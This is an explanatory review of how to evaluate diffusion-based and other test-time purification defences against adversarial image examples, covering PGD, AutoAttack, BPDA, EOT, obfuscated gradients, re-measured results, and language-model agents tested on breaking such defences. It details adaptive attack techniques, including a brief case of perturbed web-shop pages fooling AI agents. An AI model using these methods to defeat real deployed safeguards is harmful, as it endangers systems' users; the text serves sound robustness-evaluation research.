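# How to evaluate test-time purification defences against adversarial examples

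## What is a purification defence, and what does its robust accuracy measure?

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The input is usually a photograph. An attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that correctly labelled the original as a frog labels the altered version as a truck. A purification defence leaves the classifier unchanged and cleans each image before classification. It passes the image through a generative model, which has learned from ordinary photographs what such images look like, to try to remove the attacker's changes.

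The usual measure for such a defence is its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classifies correctly under attack. DiffPure, a purification defence from 2022, has scored from about 90% to below 20% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The defence itself changed little between these evaluations, and most of the spread comes from differences in the attacks and scoring rules.

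### The attacker's problem

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as an input that is close to the original image but that the classifier labels incorrectly. Let $x$ be the original image, written as a vector of pixel values between 0 and 1, and let $y$ be its true label. The attacker may submit any $x+\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$ whose pixel values are also between 0 and 1. With $p=\infty$, the limit applies to the largest change in any single value, and with $p=2$, to the Euclidean length of the whole change. On CIFAR-10, researchers usually use the $\ell_\infty$ limit $\epsilon = 8/255$, which allows each colour value to change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

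The threat model specifies this limit and what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights and every detail of the defence. Athalye and colleagues exclude only the outcomes of any random draws the defence makes while it runs, though the attacker still knows their distribution. A black-box attacker knows none of the internals, and a grey-box attacker knows some of them. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) test only the white-box case because it is the hardest for the defender.

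Once the threat model is fixed, the attack is an optimisation problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights of the classifier $f_\theta$, and the loss $L$ grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches the allowed ball for the perturbation that gives the highest loss. The outer minimisation is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and fits the weights to classify them correctly.

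During evaluation the weights are fixed, so only the inner problem remains. If $L$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the expectation is the share of images for which a perfect attacker could cause a wrong label. The true robust accuracy is one minus that share.

The common tool for the inner problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at $x$ or at a random point near it, and repeats

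$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\big(f(x^{(k)}),y\big)\Big)$$

Each round moves every pixel value by the step size $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ brings the result back into the allowed ball. The attack uses a smooth loss, usually cross-entropy, in place of the 0–1 loss, which has no useful gradient.

PGD needs tuning, and a badly tuned attack makes a defence look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which the evaluator doesn't have to tune. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size, a third gradient-based attack that looks for the smallest sufficient perturbation, and a random search that uses no gradients. The defence fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.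 A separate version handles randomised defences.

### Why the measured figure is an upper estimate

A real attack stops after finitely many steps and returns some perturbation $\hat\delta$, which need not be the worst one, $\delta^*$. The loss at $\hat\delta$ is at most the loss at $\delta^*$, so a perfect attacker would succeed on every image where the real attack does, and possibly on others. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) therefore notes that a sub-optimal attack gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. On a fixed set of images, and for a classifier without randomness, the measured robust accuracy can be too high but not too low.

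One CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests shows how large the error can get. It classified 81.30% of the unperturbed images correctly. Self-tuning PGD with the cross-entropy loss lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%, which looks like near-perfect robustness. The random search lowered it to 47.99%, PGD with a different loss to 41.16%, and the smallest-perturbation attack to 40.73%. When an image counted as misclassified if any of these attacks succeeded, accuracy was 40.22%. The network's raw outputs were so large that the cross-entropy gradient rounded to zero at almost every pixel, so the first attack had almost no gradient to follow. Dividing the outputs by a constant made PGD far more effective without changing any of the network's decisions.

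That network was not unusual. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of them. The gap exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases, and one model fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

A mathematical proof can sometimes set a lower bound on the true value as well. For one classifier of handwritten digits in the same study, a proof showed that at least 93.32% of the test images were safe, and AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so the true value is known to within 0.64 percentage points. DiffPure's published accuracy has no such proof. The evidence for defences like this consists of failed attacks, and Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack shows a defence can be bypassed, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

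### Defences that work at test time

An adversarially trained network is a static defence because it applies the same computation to every input after training. A test-time defence does extra computation for each input, through optimisation or sampling, before producing a prediction. Croce and colleagues divide test-time defences into those that alter the input, which is called purification, and those that alter the model's weights or activations.

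A purifier learns only from clean images, without reference to any attack or classifier, so it can be added to an existing classifier without retraining it. Adversarial training requires retraining the network and mainly protects it against the kind of perturbation used in training. Before diffusion models, researchers tried other generative models as purifiers, but these defences generally did worse than adversarial training once the attacker took the purifier into account.

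Purification adds computation at inference. The nine test-time defences that Croce and colleagues examined took between 2 and 518 times as long to run as the underlying classifier. A gradient-based attack has to repeat that computation many times, so testing the defence is even slower than using it.

### DiffPure step by step

A diffusion model has a forward process and a reverse process. The forward process, which is not learned, gradually adds Gaussian noise to an image until only noise is left. For the reverse process, a neural network learns to predict the noise in a noised image from that image and its noise level. The model generates a new image by starting from pure noise, then repeatedly predicting the noise and removing a little of it.

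*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which partly noises an image and then denoises it. Time runs from $t=0$, the image as received, to $t=1$, pure noise, and the noising stops at a fixed time $t^*$ in between. The defence processes an input $x_a$, adversarial or not, as follows.

1. It adds noise up to time $t^*$. A single formula does this in one go:

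$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \alpha(t)=e^{-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, and $\beta$ is a fixed schedule that sets how fast noise is added. As $t^*$ grows, $\alpha$ shrinks, so the proportion of noise to image increases.

2. It denoises back to time 0. With a small step $h$, each denoising step calls the network once and adds fresh Gaussian noise $z$:

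$$x(t-h) = x(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\big[x(t)+2s_\theta(x(t),t)\big]h + \sqrt{\beta(t)h}\;z$$

The network's output $s_\theta$ estimates the direction in which images become more probable at that noise level.

3. It gives the result to the unchanged classifier and reports the label.

Nie and colleagues used $h=0.001$ and, for their main CIFAR-10 result, $t^*=0.1$, which gives about a hundred denoising steps per image. The defence adds random noise at the start and at every step, so two runs on the same image produce slightly different pictures and occasionally different labels.

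The argument for adding noise is a theorem. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean images after noising to time $t$, and $q_t$ the distribution of adversarial images after the same treatment. Nie and colleagues measure the gap between them by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is zero only when the two distributions coincide, and prove that

$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}(p_t\|q_t)}{\partial t} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,D_F(p_t\|q_t) \le 0$$

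The Fisher divergence $D_F$ is the average squared difference between the gradients of the two log-densities, and it is also zero only when the distributions are equal. The gap therefore shrinks as long as the distributions differ. With enough noise, an adversarial image and a clean one are practically indistinguishable to the denoiser.

The theorem does not specify how much noise is enough, and a rough calculation suggests that $t^*=0.1$ is well short of it. With the linear noise schedule and the −1 to 1 pixel scale usually used for diffusion models, the noise at $t^*=0.1$ has a standard deviation of about 0.32 per value. That is about five times the largest change the 8/255 limit allows, so the noise hides the perturbation in any single value. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the attacker chooses all the changes together. If every value moves by the full 8/255, the noised versions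 of the clean and adversarial images are still centred about ten standard deviations apart along the direction of the perturbation. The defence may work anyway because the denoiser is not given that direction, but the theorem does not rule out a perturbation that steers the denoiser itself.

Turning up the noise has a cost of its own, because it wipes out the content of the picture along with the perturbation. A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image $\hat x(0)$ and the clean original. If the network's output has bounded size, then with probability at least $1-\rho$

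$$\|\hat x(0)-x\| \le \|\delta\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1}\;C_\rho + \gamma(t^*)\,C_s, \qquad \gamma(t^*)=\tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds$$

where $C_\rho$ depends on the number of pixel values and the chosen probability, and $C_s$ on the bound for the network. The last two terms grow with $t^*$. This bound is smallest at $t^*=0$, where there is no purification at all, so it describes only the cost of noise and cannot pick the best setting.

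Nie and colleagues chose $t^*$ by experiment. As they raised it, accuracy on clean images fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose and then fell, peaking at a $t^*$ between 0.075 and 0.15 depending on the type of perturbation. On CIFAR-10, raising $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.03% to 89.02% and increased robust accuracy under one of their attacks from 77.43% to 81.40%.

### Gradients through a purifier

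An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of a particular defence and targets the whole of it. Against DiffPure, the attack has to backpropagate from the classifier's loss through a hundred denoising steps, and doing this naively uses more memory with each step. The gradients also change from run to run. Two older techniques address these difficulties.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), from Athalye and colleagues, avoids differentiating the purifier. The attacker runs the real purifier $g$ forwards and pretends on the way back that it was some simple function, most often the identity. Since a purifier is supposed to return nearly the image it received, $g(x)\approx x$, the gradient of the classifier at the purified image serves as an approximate gradient for the whole:

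$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

An attacker can handle the randomness with expectation over transformation (EOT), which maximises the average loss over the random transformations $t$. Because $\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_t f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_t \nabla f(t(x))$, averaging the gradients from several random runs estimates the gradient of the average loss. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed EOT for physical objects, including a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from most viewpoints.

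### The results of 2022

Nie and colleagues reported several robust accuracies for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, each from a different attack. The results below all use an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, $t^*=0.1$ and the same WideResNet-28-10 classifier.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack on the bare classifier, its images then fed to DiffPure | 89.58% |
| Random search without gradients | 85.42% |
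| BPDA with EOT | 81.40% |
| Self-tuning PGD with EOT on the whole defence | 75.91% |
| AutoAttack on the whole defence, the lower result of its two versions | 70.64% |

Accuracy on clean images was 89.02%, so the first attack did no measurable damage to the purified classifier. It reduced the bare classifier's accuracy to zero, but it did not take the purifier into account. Accuracy falls by almost twenty points from the top of the table to the bottom, and by the argument above only the lowest figure counts as an estimate of robustness.

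The main reported result was that lowest figure, 70.64%. Among networks of the same architecture adversarially trained without extra data, the best in the comparison reached 65.24%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes, DiffPure reached 40.93% with a ResNet-50 classifier under the tighter limit of 4/255, and the best baseline reached 37.89%. All these robust accuracies come from random subsets of 512 test images.

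The evidence that DiffPure handles unforeseen attacks looked even stronger. A network adversarially trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations had a robust accuracy of 49.0% under the $\ell_\infty$ attack it was trained against, 19.2% under an $\ell_2$ attack, and 4.8% under an attack that distorts the image geometrically. DiffPure, with a ResNet-50 and a slightly larger $t^*$, had 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% under the same three attacks.

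In the same work, Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising steps with a deterministic version of the reverse process. Clean accuracy rose slightly, to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They took this as a sign that randomness protects the classifier. It could equally mean that randomness protected the defence from this particular attack, and a single robust accuracy cannot distinguish between these explanations.

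Later evaluations found lower robust accuracy than the 2022 figures. Lee and Kim computed the gradients differently and measured 63.60% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD with EOT. Others have since measured lower accuracy still.

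## Why must the attack be designed for the particular defence?

In the 2022 tests, AutoAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy far more when it targeted the whole defence than when it targeted only the classifier. But even an attack on the whole defence can fail against a defence that isn't robust. PGD and similar attacks depend on the gradient to raise the loss, and a defence can make that gradient unreliable without making its classifier any harder to fool.

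### How a standard attack fails

Athalye and colleagues call this problem obfuscated gradients. Adversarial examples still exist within the allowed limit, but following the gradient does not lead to them. Athalye and colleagues describe three causes, and all three can be present in a purifier.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. If a defence rounds pixel values or compresses the image as a JPEG, a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the output, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and the attack has no direction to follow. Numerical problems can accidentally have the same effect, as in the network from Croce and Hein's tests whose cross-entropy gradient rounded to zero.

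Defences that draw random numbers at test time produce stochastic gradients, so the gradient from a single backward pass is a poor guide to the next run. Athalye and colleagues studied one such defence, which switches off neurons at random and whose original evaluation used a single gradient step. They ran a longer attack that averaged the gradient over ten draws at every step, and the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to zero under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.031 (about 8/255).

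Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a network many times and feeds each output back in as the next input. If $J_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of step $i$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L = J_1^{\top} J_2^{\top} \cdots J_n^{\top}\, \nabla_{x_n} L$$

where $x_n$ is the output of the last step. If every step shrinks the gradient by a tenth, a hundred steps leave $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003% of it. If every step enlarges it by a tenth, it grows almost 14,000-fold.

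An evaluator can also compute the attack on the wrong model. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model, called the surrogate, and tries it on another. Many researchers have tested purification defences this way, attacking the classifier alone and then feeding the perturbed inputs to the purifier. This measures protection against an attacker who doesn't know the purifier is there.

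*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) gives a recent example from AI agents that read web-shop pages. Against an attacker unaware of the defence, robust accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added Gaussian noise. When the attacker knew which transformation the agent applied, accuracy fell to 8.3% for compression, attacked using BPDA, and to 12.1% for noise, attacked using EOT. The samples were small, but the confidence intervals for the unaware and informed attackers do not overlap.

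Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms of obfuscated gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images, although it could replace the picture altogether.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- Raising the perturbation limit does not raise the success rate.

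Thermometer encoding is a defence that turns each pixel value into a string of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy against the original paper's white-box attack but only 67% against a black-box attack, which used adversarial examples made on a different model. The lower black-box accuracy was a sign that the white-box attack was too weak. An attack using BPDA then reduced accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training reached without the encoding.

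These five symptoms are useful warnings, but their absence is only weak evidence that an evaluation is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the symptoms as a sufficient test, although they do not cover every case. For example, in the 2022 tests of DiffPure, random search did worse than the gradient attacks on the whole defence, as it should, but the reported robust accuracy of 70.64% was still 24 points higher than Lee and Kim measured a year later.

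### Adaptive attacks from 2018 to 2020

Athalye and colleagues also say that an adaptive attack must be designed after every detail of the defence is fixed. If the defence later changes, a new attack must be designed.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks designed to overcome this circumvented six of them completely and one partially.

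Two of the seven defences were early purifiers. PixelDefend used a generative model to look for the most probable image close to the input, and reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It dismissed an attack through the whole defence because the gradients would vanish and the attack would need too much computation. BPDA avoids both problems, and it reduced accuracy to 9%.

Defense-GAN replaced each input with a nearby image produced by a generative network, on the theory that adversarial examples lie outside the range of natural-looking images. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples inside that range. A perfect purifier of this kind would return them unchanged, but the real one distorted them. A second attack, using BPDA, therefore succeeded only 45% of the time, and the defence's remaining accuracy came from flaws in the purifier rather than from the principle behind it.

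Attackers can also avoid the gradient problem in loops like these with what Athalye and colleagues call reparameterisation. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the purifier $g$ leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$, and then optimises over $z$. The gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defence papers that attempted adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and circumvented every one, using only known techniques. A common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without working out what the new defence required.

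Mixup Inference shows how a small mistake in attack design can make a defence look effective. The defence blends the input with other images, runs the classifier on each blend and averages the outputs. In the original evaluation, it kept roughly 57% accuracy under an adaptive attack that ran PGD several times and averaged the resulting perturbations. The classifier without the defence had 42.5%. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed gradients through the complete blending procedure and averaged them at each step of a single attack. This reduced accuracy to 43.9%, which removed nearly all of the gain. Their attack worked better because averaging gradients gives PGD a stable direction, while averaging several failed perturbations doesn't produce a good one.

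ME-Net is closer to purification. It deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image by matrix estimation. The ME-Net paper used BPDA with the identity, which seems the right tool, but did not average over the random deletions. That attack left 35% accuracy, and averaging over forty draws per step lowered it to 15%. A version combined with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, while the same architecture kept more than 40% with adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues also found that, on CIFAR-10, the reconstruction mostly resembled the image with the pixels missing, rather than the original image as the identity approximation assumes.

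They concluded that "adaptive attacks cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen.

### Nine test-time defences attacked again

Croce and colleagues did the same kind of study on nine test-time defences. The nine did not include DiffPure, which came out in the same year, but one of them is closely related to it. The table identifies each defence by the first author of the work that proposed it. The last column gives the robust accuracy of the underlying static model, without the test-time part. Unless marked otherwise, the results are for CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255.

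| Defence | What it does at test time | Inference time, static model = 1 | Reported | Re-measured | Static model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang | passes features through a differential-equation layer | 2 | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Qian | takes one step towards what a discriminator rates as clean | 4 | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Alfarra | raises confidence in the predicted class | 8 | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
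| Hwang | takes ten steps to lower a discriminator's suspicion | 40 | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Wu | shifts the input to raise the loss summed over all classes | 46 | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Chen (limit 2/255) | corrects activations inside the network | 59 | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Yoon | adds noise and denoises with a score network | 176 | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Mao | restores consistency between altered copies of the image | 407 | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
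| Shi | makes predictions on altered copies agree | 518 | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

Chen originally claimed 50%. Croce and colleagues had to train their own model, and they measured the 34.5% with the original type of attack. They also tested Mao's defence on batches of 50 images instead of 512, which may have weakened it.

Every re-measured figure is lower than the reported one, and four of the nine defences lost more than half their reported accuracy. Five of the defences (Kang, Alfarra, Hwang, Wu and Mao) start from a network that is already robust through adversarial training. As the last column shows, none of the five improves on that network, and four score lower than the network alone. This can happen because a procedure that alters every input will sometimes turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

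The defences from Kang, Wu and Mao lose only one or two points, which is weak evidence of harm, so the safer reading is that they add nothing. The other four defences are applied to networks with little or no robustness. Three of these defences gain about four to six points, and only Yoon's gains a substantial amount.

More computation at test time did not make the defences more robust either. Shi's defence was the slowest of the nine and had the lowest re-measured accuracy.

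### Three attacks in detail

Yoon's defence works much like DiffPure. It adds Gaussian noise to the image and then takes ten deterministic denoising steps. It does this for ten noised copies and averages the classifier's outputs, so one prediction requires ten runs of the classifier and two hundred of the score network. The strongest attack in the original evaluation was PGD with EOT and the identity form of BPDA.

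Croce and colleagues point out that BPDA was unnecessary because the defence consists entirely of forward passes through neural networks, which ordinary backpropagation can differentiate. They ran ten steps of self-tuning PGD on the full defence, averaging the gradient over 200 random runs at each step. Robust accuracy dropped from the reported 69.71% to 33.7%, while accuracy on clean images was 86.9%. The identity approximation assumes that the purifier passes every small change straight through. A denoiser removes some changes and keeps others, so an attack that ignores this may produce only perturbations that the purifier then removes.

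Shi's defence trains the classifier together with a side task, giving similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image. At test time it adjusts the input with five steps of gradient descent to make the outputs agree better. It repeats this for eleven limits on the adjustment and keeps the best result. The reported 51.02% came from a single-step attack on the static model, transferred to the defence. In the original tests the single-step attack was often stronger than PGD, and this is one of the five symptoms.

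The usual BPDA would take the classifier's gradient at the final purified image. Croce and colleagues averaged it over the images $x_1,\dots,x_m$ that the purifier passes through on the way:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x L\big(f(x),y\big)\Big|_{x=x_i}$$

Intuitively, this pushes the whole path towards misclassification, so the purifier has no correctly classified image to reach. With 1,000 steps, the attack reduced accuracy to 3.7%.

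Alfarra's defence takes the classifier's prediction for an input, then moves the input by two gradient steps that make the classifier more confident in that prediction, right or wrong. Raising confidence in a label doesn't change the label, so apart from rare numerical effects the defence makes the same decisions as the static model. But it also makes the classifier very confident on almost every input, so the loss becomes nearly flat. This hampers PGD and black-box attacks that use confidence scores.

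Croce and colleagues therefore used RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted label. With 10,000 queries per image, it lowered the defended model's accuracy from the reported 79.2% to 66.6%, the same as the static model's accuracy under this attack. Perturbations computed on the static model lowered the accuracy of both models to 63.7%. The original evaluation had also included label-only attacks, which left accuracy at 86.0% with and without the defence. Since clean accuracy was 88.0%, those attacks had barely worked on either model, and Croce and colleagues suspect an incorrect set-up or too few iterations.

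### The transfer pitfall

Some of the inflated figures came from a default setting in AutoAttack's software. AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example or when the model already misclassifies the image. This doesn't affect the model's own score under attack, but it inflates the score of a different defence tested on the returned images. If the static model is robust on 54% of the images, at least 54% of the "adversarial" images are clean, and the defence classifies most of those correctly.

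AutoAttack also does not go on to increase the model's confidence in a wrong label once it has found one. If an image has only just crossed the decision boundary, almost any processing of the input might push it back.

Kang's defence shows the effect most clearly. The static model's accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.9%. When Croce and colleagues transferred AutoAttack's output to the defence, its accuracy was 60.9%, an apparent gain of seven points. When they instead transferred images that maximised the loss, whether or not those images had fooled the static model, its accuracy was 52.2%. With an $\ell_2$ limit, the corresponding figures were 59.1%, 66.8% and 58.2%. The same defence therefore appeared to improve accuracy or slightly reduce it, depending on which images were transferred.

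The same thing happened with Mao's defence, which scored 67.0% on the images AutoAttack returned and 63.9% on high-loss ones. AutoAttack had appeared weaker than plain PGD in both Mao's and Wu's original evaluations, even though it is an ensemble that includes two improved versions of PGD. It probably appeared weaker because some of the images it returned were clean.

DiffPure's 89.58% accuracy on transferred AutoAttack images is a slightly different case, because AutoAttack had fooled the bare classifier on every image. AutoAttack returns the clean image only when its attack fails, so none of the transferred images were clean. But many of them may have been barely across the classifier's decision boundary.

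### What the recommendations detect

Croce and colleagues end with six recommendations for evaluating test-time defences. Each would have caught at least one of the errors they found in their case study.

1. Transfer attacks from the static model and from other models, and pass on the high-loss images even where the attack failed. This exposes a defence like Alfarra's, which hides the gradient but keeps the old decision boundary.
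2. Run black-box attacks on the defence and on the static model, including one that reads only labels. If the defence does no better than the static model here, its advantage under gradient attacks probably came from bad gradients.
3. Attack the full defence with real gradients wherever possible, using several losses and restarts. Yoon's and Qian's evaluations failed this test. Qian's defence takes a single differentiable step, and a direct attack reduced its accuracy from 65.07% to 12.6%.
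4. If the gradients are missing or vanish, use BPDA and try more than one substitute for the backward pass. This detects robustness that depends on one poor approximation, as with Shi's defence.
5. Average over the randomness, or remove it by fixing the random seed at each attack step. Comparing the two shows how much of the accuracy comes from the random draws. For Mao's defence it was little: 58.4% with randomness and EOT, and 56.4% with a fixed seed.
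6. Design an attack for the specific defence, and check that it beats the attacks that ignore the defence. If it doesn't, the adaptive attack is faulty. Hwang's own adaptive attack was no better than a transferred one, but when Croce and colleagues attacked the defence directly, accuracy was 43.8% compared with 56.0% under transfer.

The case study describes its results as disappointing, but still considers test-time defences promising and says that nine failures do not refute the general idea. It also suggests that slow inference could become an advantage if the defender's extra computation requires even more computation from the attacker.

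Athalye and colleagues would probably not count the extra computation an attack needs as robustness. They argue that a threat model should not artificially limit the attacker's computing power. In their view, a defence does not become more robust if generating adversarial examples for it takes ten seconds instead of one. The extra computation may still deter a real attacker, but evaluators on academic budgets will also stop early, which makes the reported accuracy harder to trust.

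### Can software design the attack?

If every defence needs its own attack, evaluation depends on the few people who know how to build one. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, say that progress has been slow even on small perturbations, partly because evaluations lack rigour. Automating the design of attacks would help, if it is possible.

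In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) disputed the claim that tailoring attacks to defences can't be automated. Because adaptive attacks reuse the same building blocks, they wrote a program that searches through combinations of them. On 24 defences it matched or beat AutoAttack, and for ten of the models it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples. This supports Tramèr and colleagues' view that no fixed attack works on every defence, but shows that a program can do some of the tailoring. The program can only combine the blocks it has, so it could not average gradients along the purifier's path, as in the attack on Shi's defence, unless someone had already added that technique.

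Language models might devise such steps themselves. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the code of 75 defences and asked for adversarial images. Of the defences, 51 were research implementations. These came from a search of more than 600,000 papers, which found 211 suitable defences with public code, but most of those would not run even after a few hours of manual effort. The other 24 were published defences rewritten for a self-study course to make them easy to analyse.

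A defence counted as broken if an attack lowered its accuracy below half its clean accuracy. In the later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the strongest ensemble of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but 37% of the research implementations. Claude Opus 4, the strongest single model named there, broke 79% and 30%.

The threshold makes these percentages hard to interpret. An adversarially trained network with 60% robust and 88% clean accuracy would stay above it even under a perfect attack. Alfarra's defence also stays above it, with 63.7% robust accuracy, even though the attack removed all the robustness the defence appeared to add. The benchmark therefore undercounts successful evaluations, and a score of 100% may be unattainable.

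The agents' failures say more about which parts of the job need an expert. Carlini and colleagues divided the task into four steps and counted how many of the 51 research implementations the best agent in their first version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got through:

| Step | Implementations completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence as a function from image to class probabilities | 31 |
| Make that function differentiable | 22 |
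| Run a single-step gradient attack | 13 |
| Run an iterative attack that breaks the defence | 11 |

Ordinary software problems caused much of the loss at the first step. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an obsolete version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in it. The later failures involved gradients. In one case the agent wrapped a non-differentiable operation in a custom gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels, which runs without error but is useless for an attack. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right fix, and Croce and colleagues' attacks on Yoon's, Shi's and Alfarra's defences all depended on that step.

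Giving the agent a published attack on the defence did not improve its success rate significantly, so lack of information was not the main obstacle. Attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. An author could easily afford to run such an agent before publishing, but the agent's failure to break the defence would be poor evidence of robustness. These results come from models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do considerably better.

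*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) states that simple algorithms such as PGD break adversarial-example defences far more effectively than any human could. This is true of the search itself, because no person could pick 3,072 pixel changes by hand, but a person still has to supply a useful gradient for PGD to follow.

Language-model agents have invented better attack algorithms in a neighbouring field. The algorithms they designed in *Claudini* (2026) outperformed more than thirty published white-box attacks on language models. Those algorithms had access to their targets' gradients, but the best agent in Carlini and colleagues' breakdown failed to obtain usable gradients for 29 of the 51 research implementations.

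## How can an attack compute gradients through a long purification?

DiffPure consists of smooth functions, so the chain rule gives its gradient exactly. The obstacle is memory, because backpropagating through a hundred denoising steps is like backpropagating through a network a hundred times as deep as the denoiser. Evaluators have worked around this in several ways, and DiffPure's measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 has ranged from about 81% to below 46% depending on the method.

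### Where the memory goes

Consider a purification with only two denoising steps. The defence noises the input $x$ to $x_2$, denoises it to $x_1$ and then to $x_0$, and passes $x_0$ to the classifier. For a DiffPure denoising step that starts from an image $u$, the matrix of derivatives is

$$J(u) = \big(1+\tfrac{1}{2}\beta h\big)I + \beta h\,\frac{\partial s_\theta}{\partial u}$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the denoising network's output, $\beta$ the noise schedule and $h$ the step size. The fresh noise in each step drops out because it is a constant once the defence has drawn it. The chain rule then gives

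$$\nabla_x L = \sqrt{\alpha}\;J(x_2)^{\top} J(x_1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{x_0} L$$

The calculation starts with the classifier's gradient at the purified image, multiplies it by the derivatives of the last denoising step, and works back through the earlier steps to the input.

For example, suppose an image has one pixel, whose clean value is either −1 or 1. Each denoising step moves a value $u$ to $u+\tfrac{1}{2}(u-u^3)$, which pulls it towards the nearer of the two. Without the noise, $x_2=0.6$ becomes $x_1=0.792$ and then $x_0=0.940$. The derivative of a step is $1+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-3u^2)$, which is 0.96 at $x_2$ and 0.559 at $x_1$. The derivative of $x_0$ with respect to $x_2$ is their product, 0.537, so a small increase in $x_2$ raises the output by about half as much.

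The attacker needs $x_1$ and $x_2$ for this, because the derivative of each step depends on its input. In a real purifier, the derivative also depends on the outputs of every layer inside the denoising network. Ordinary backpropagation stores all these values during the forward pass and keeps them until the backward pass has used them. If one call of the network produces $M$ bytes of such values, $T$ denoising steps need about $TM$ bytes of memory.

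On CIFAR-10, Lee and Kim reached the limit of 40 GB of graphics memory at 20 denoising steps, a fifth of the number DiffPure uses. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) ran out of memory beyond 150 steps with a different purifier, which takes 1,500 steps per image.

### Replacing the purifier with the identity

BPDA with the identity sets every $J$ to the identity matrix, so memory use no longer depends on the number of steps. In the one-pixel example, the estimated derivative is 1 instead of 0.537. This error would not affect PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ limit, which uses only the derivative's sign.

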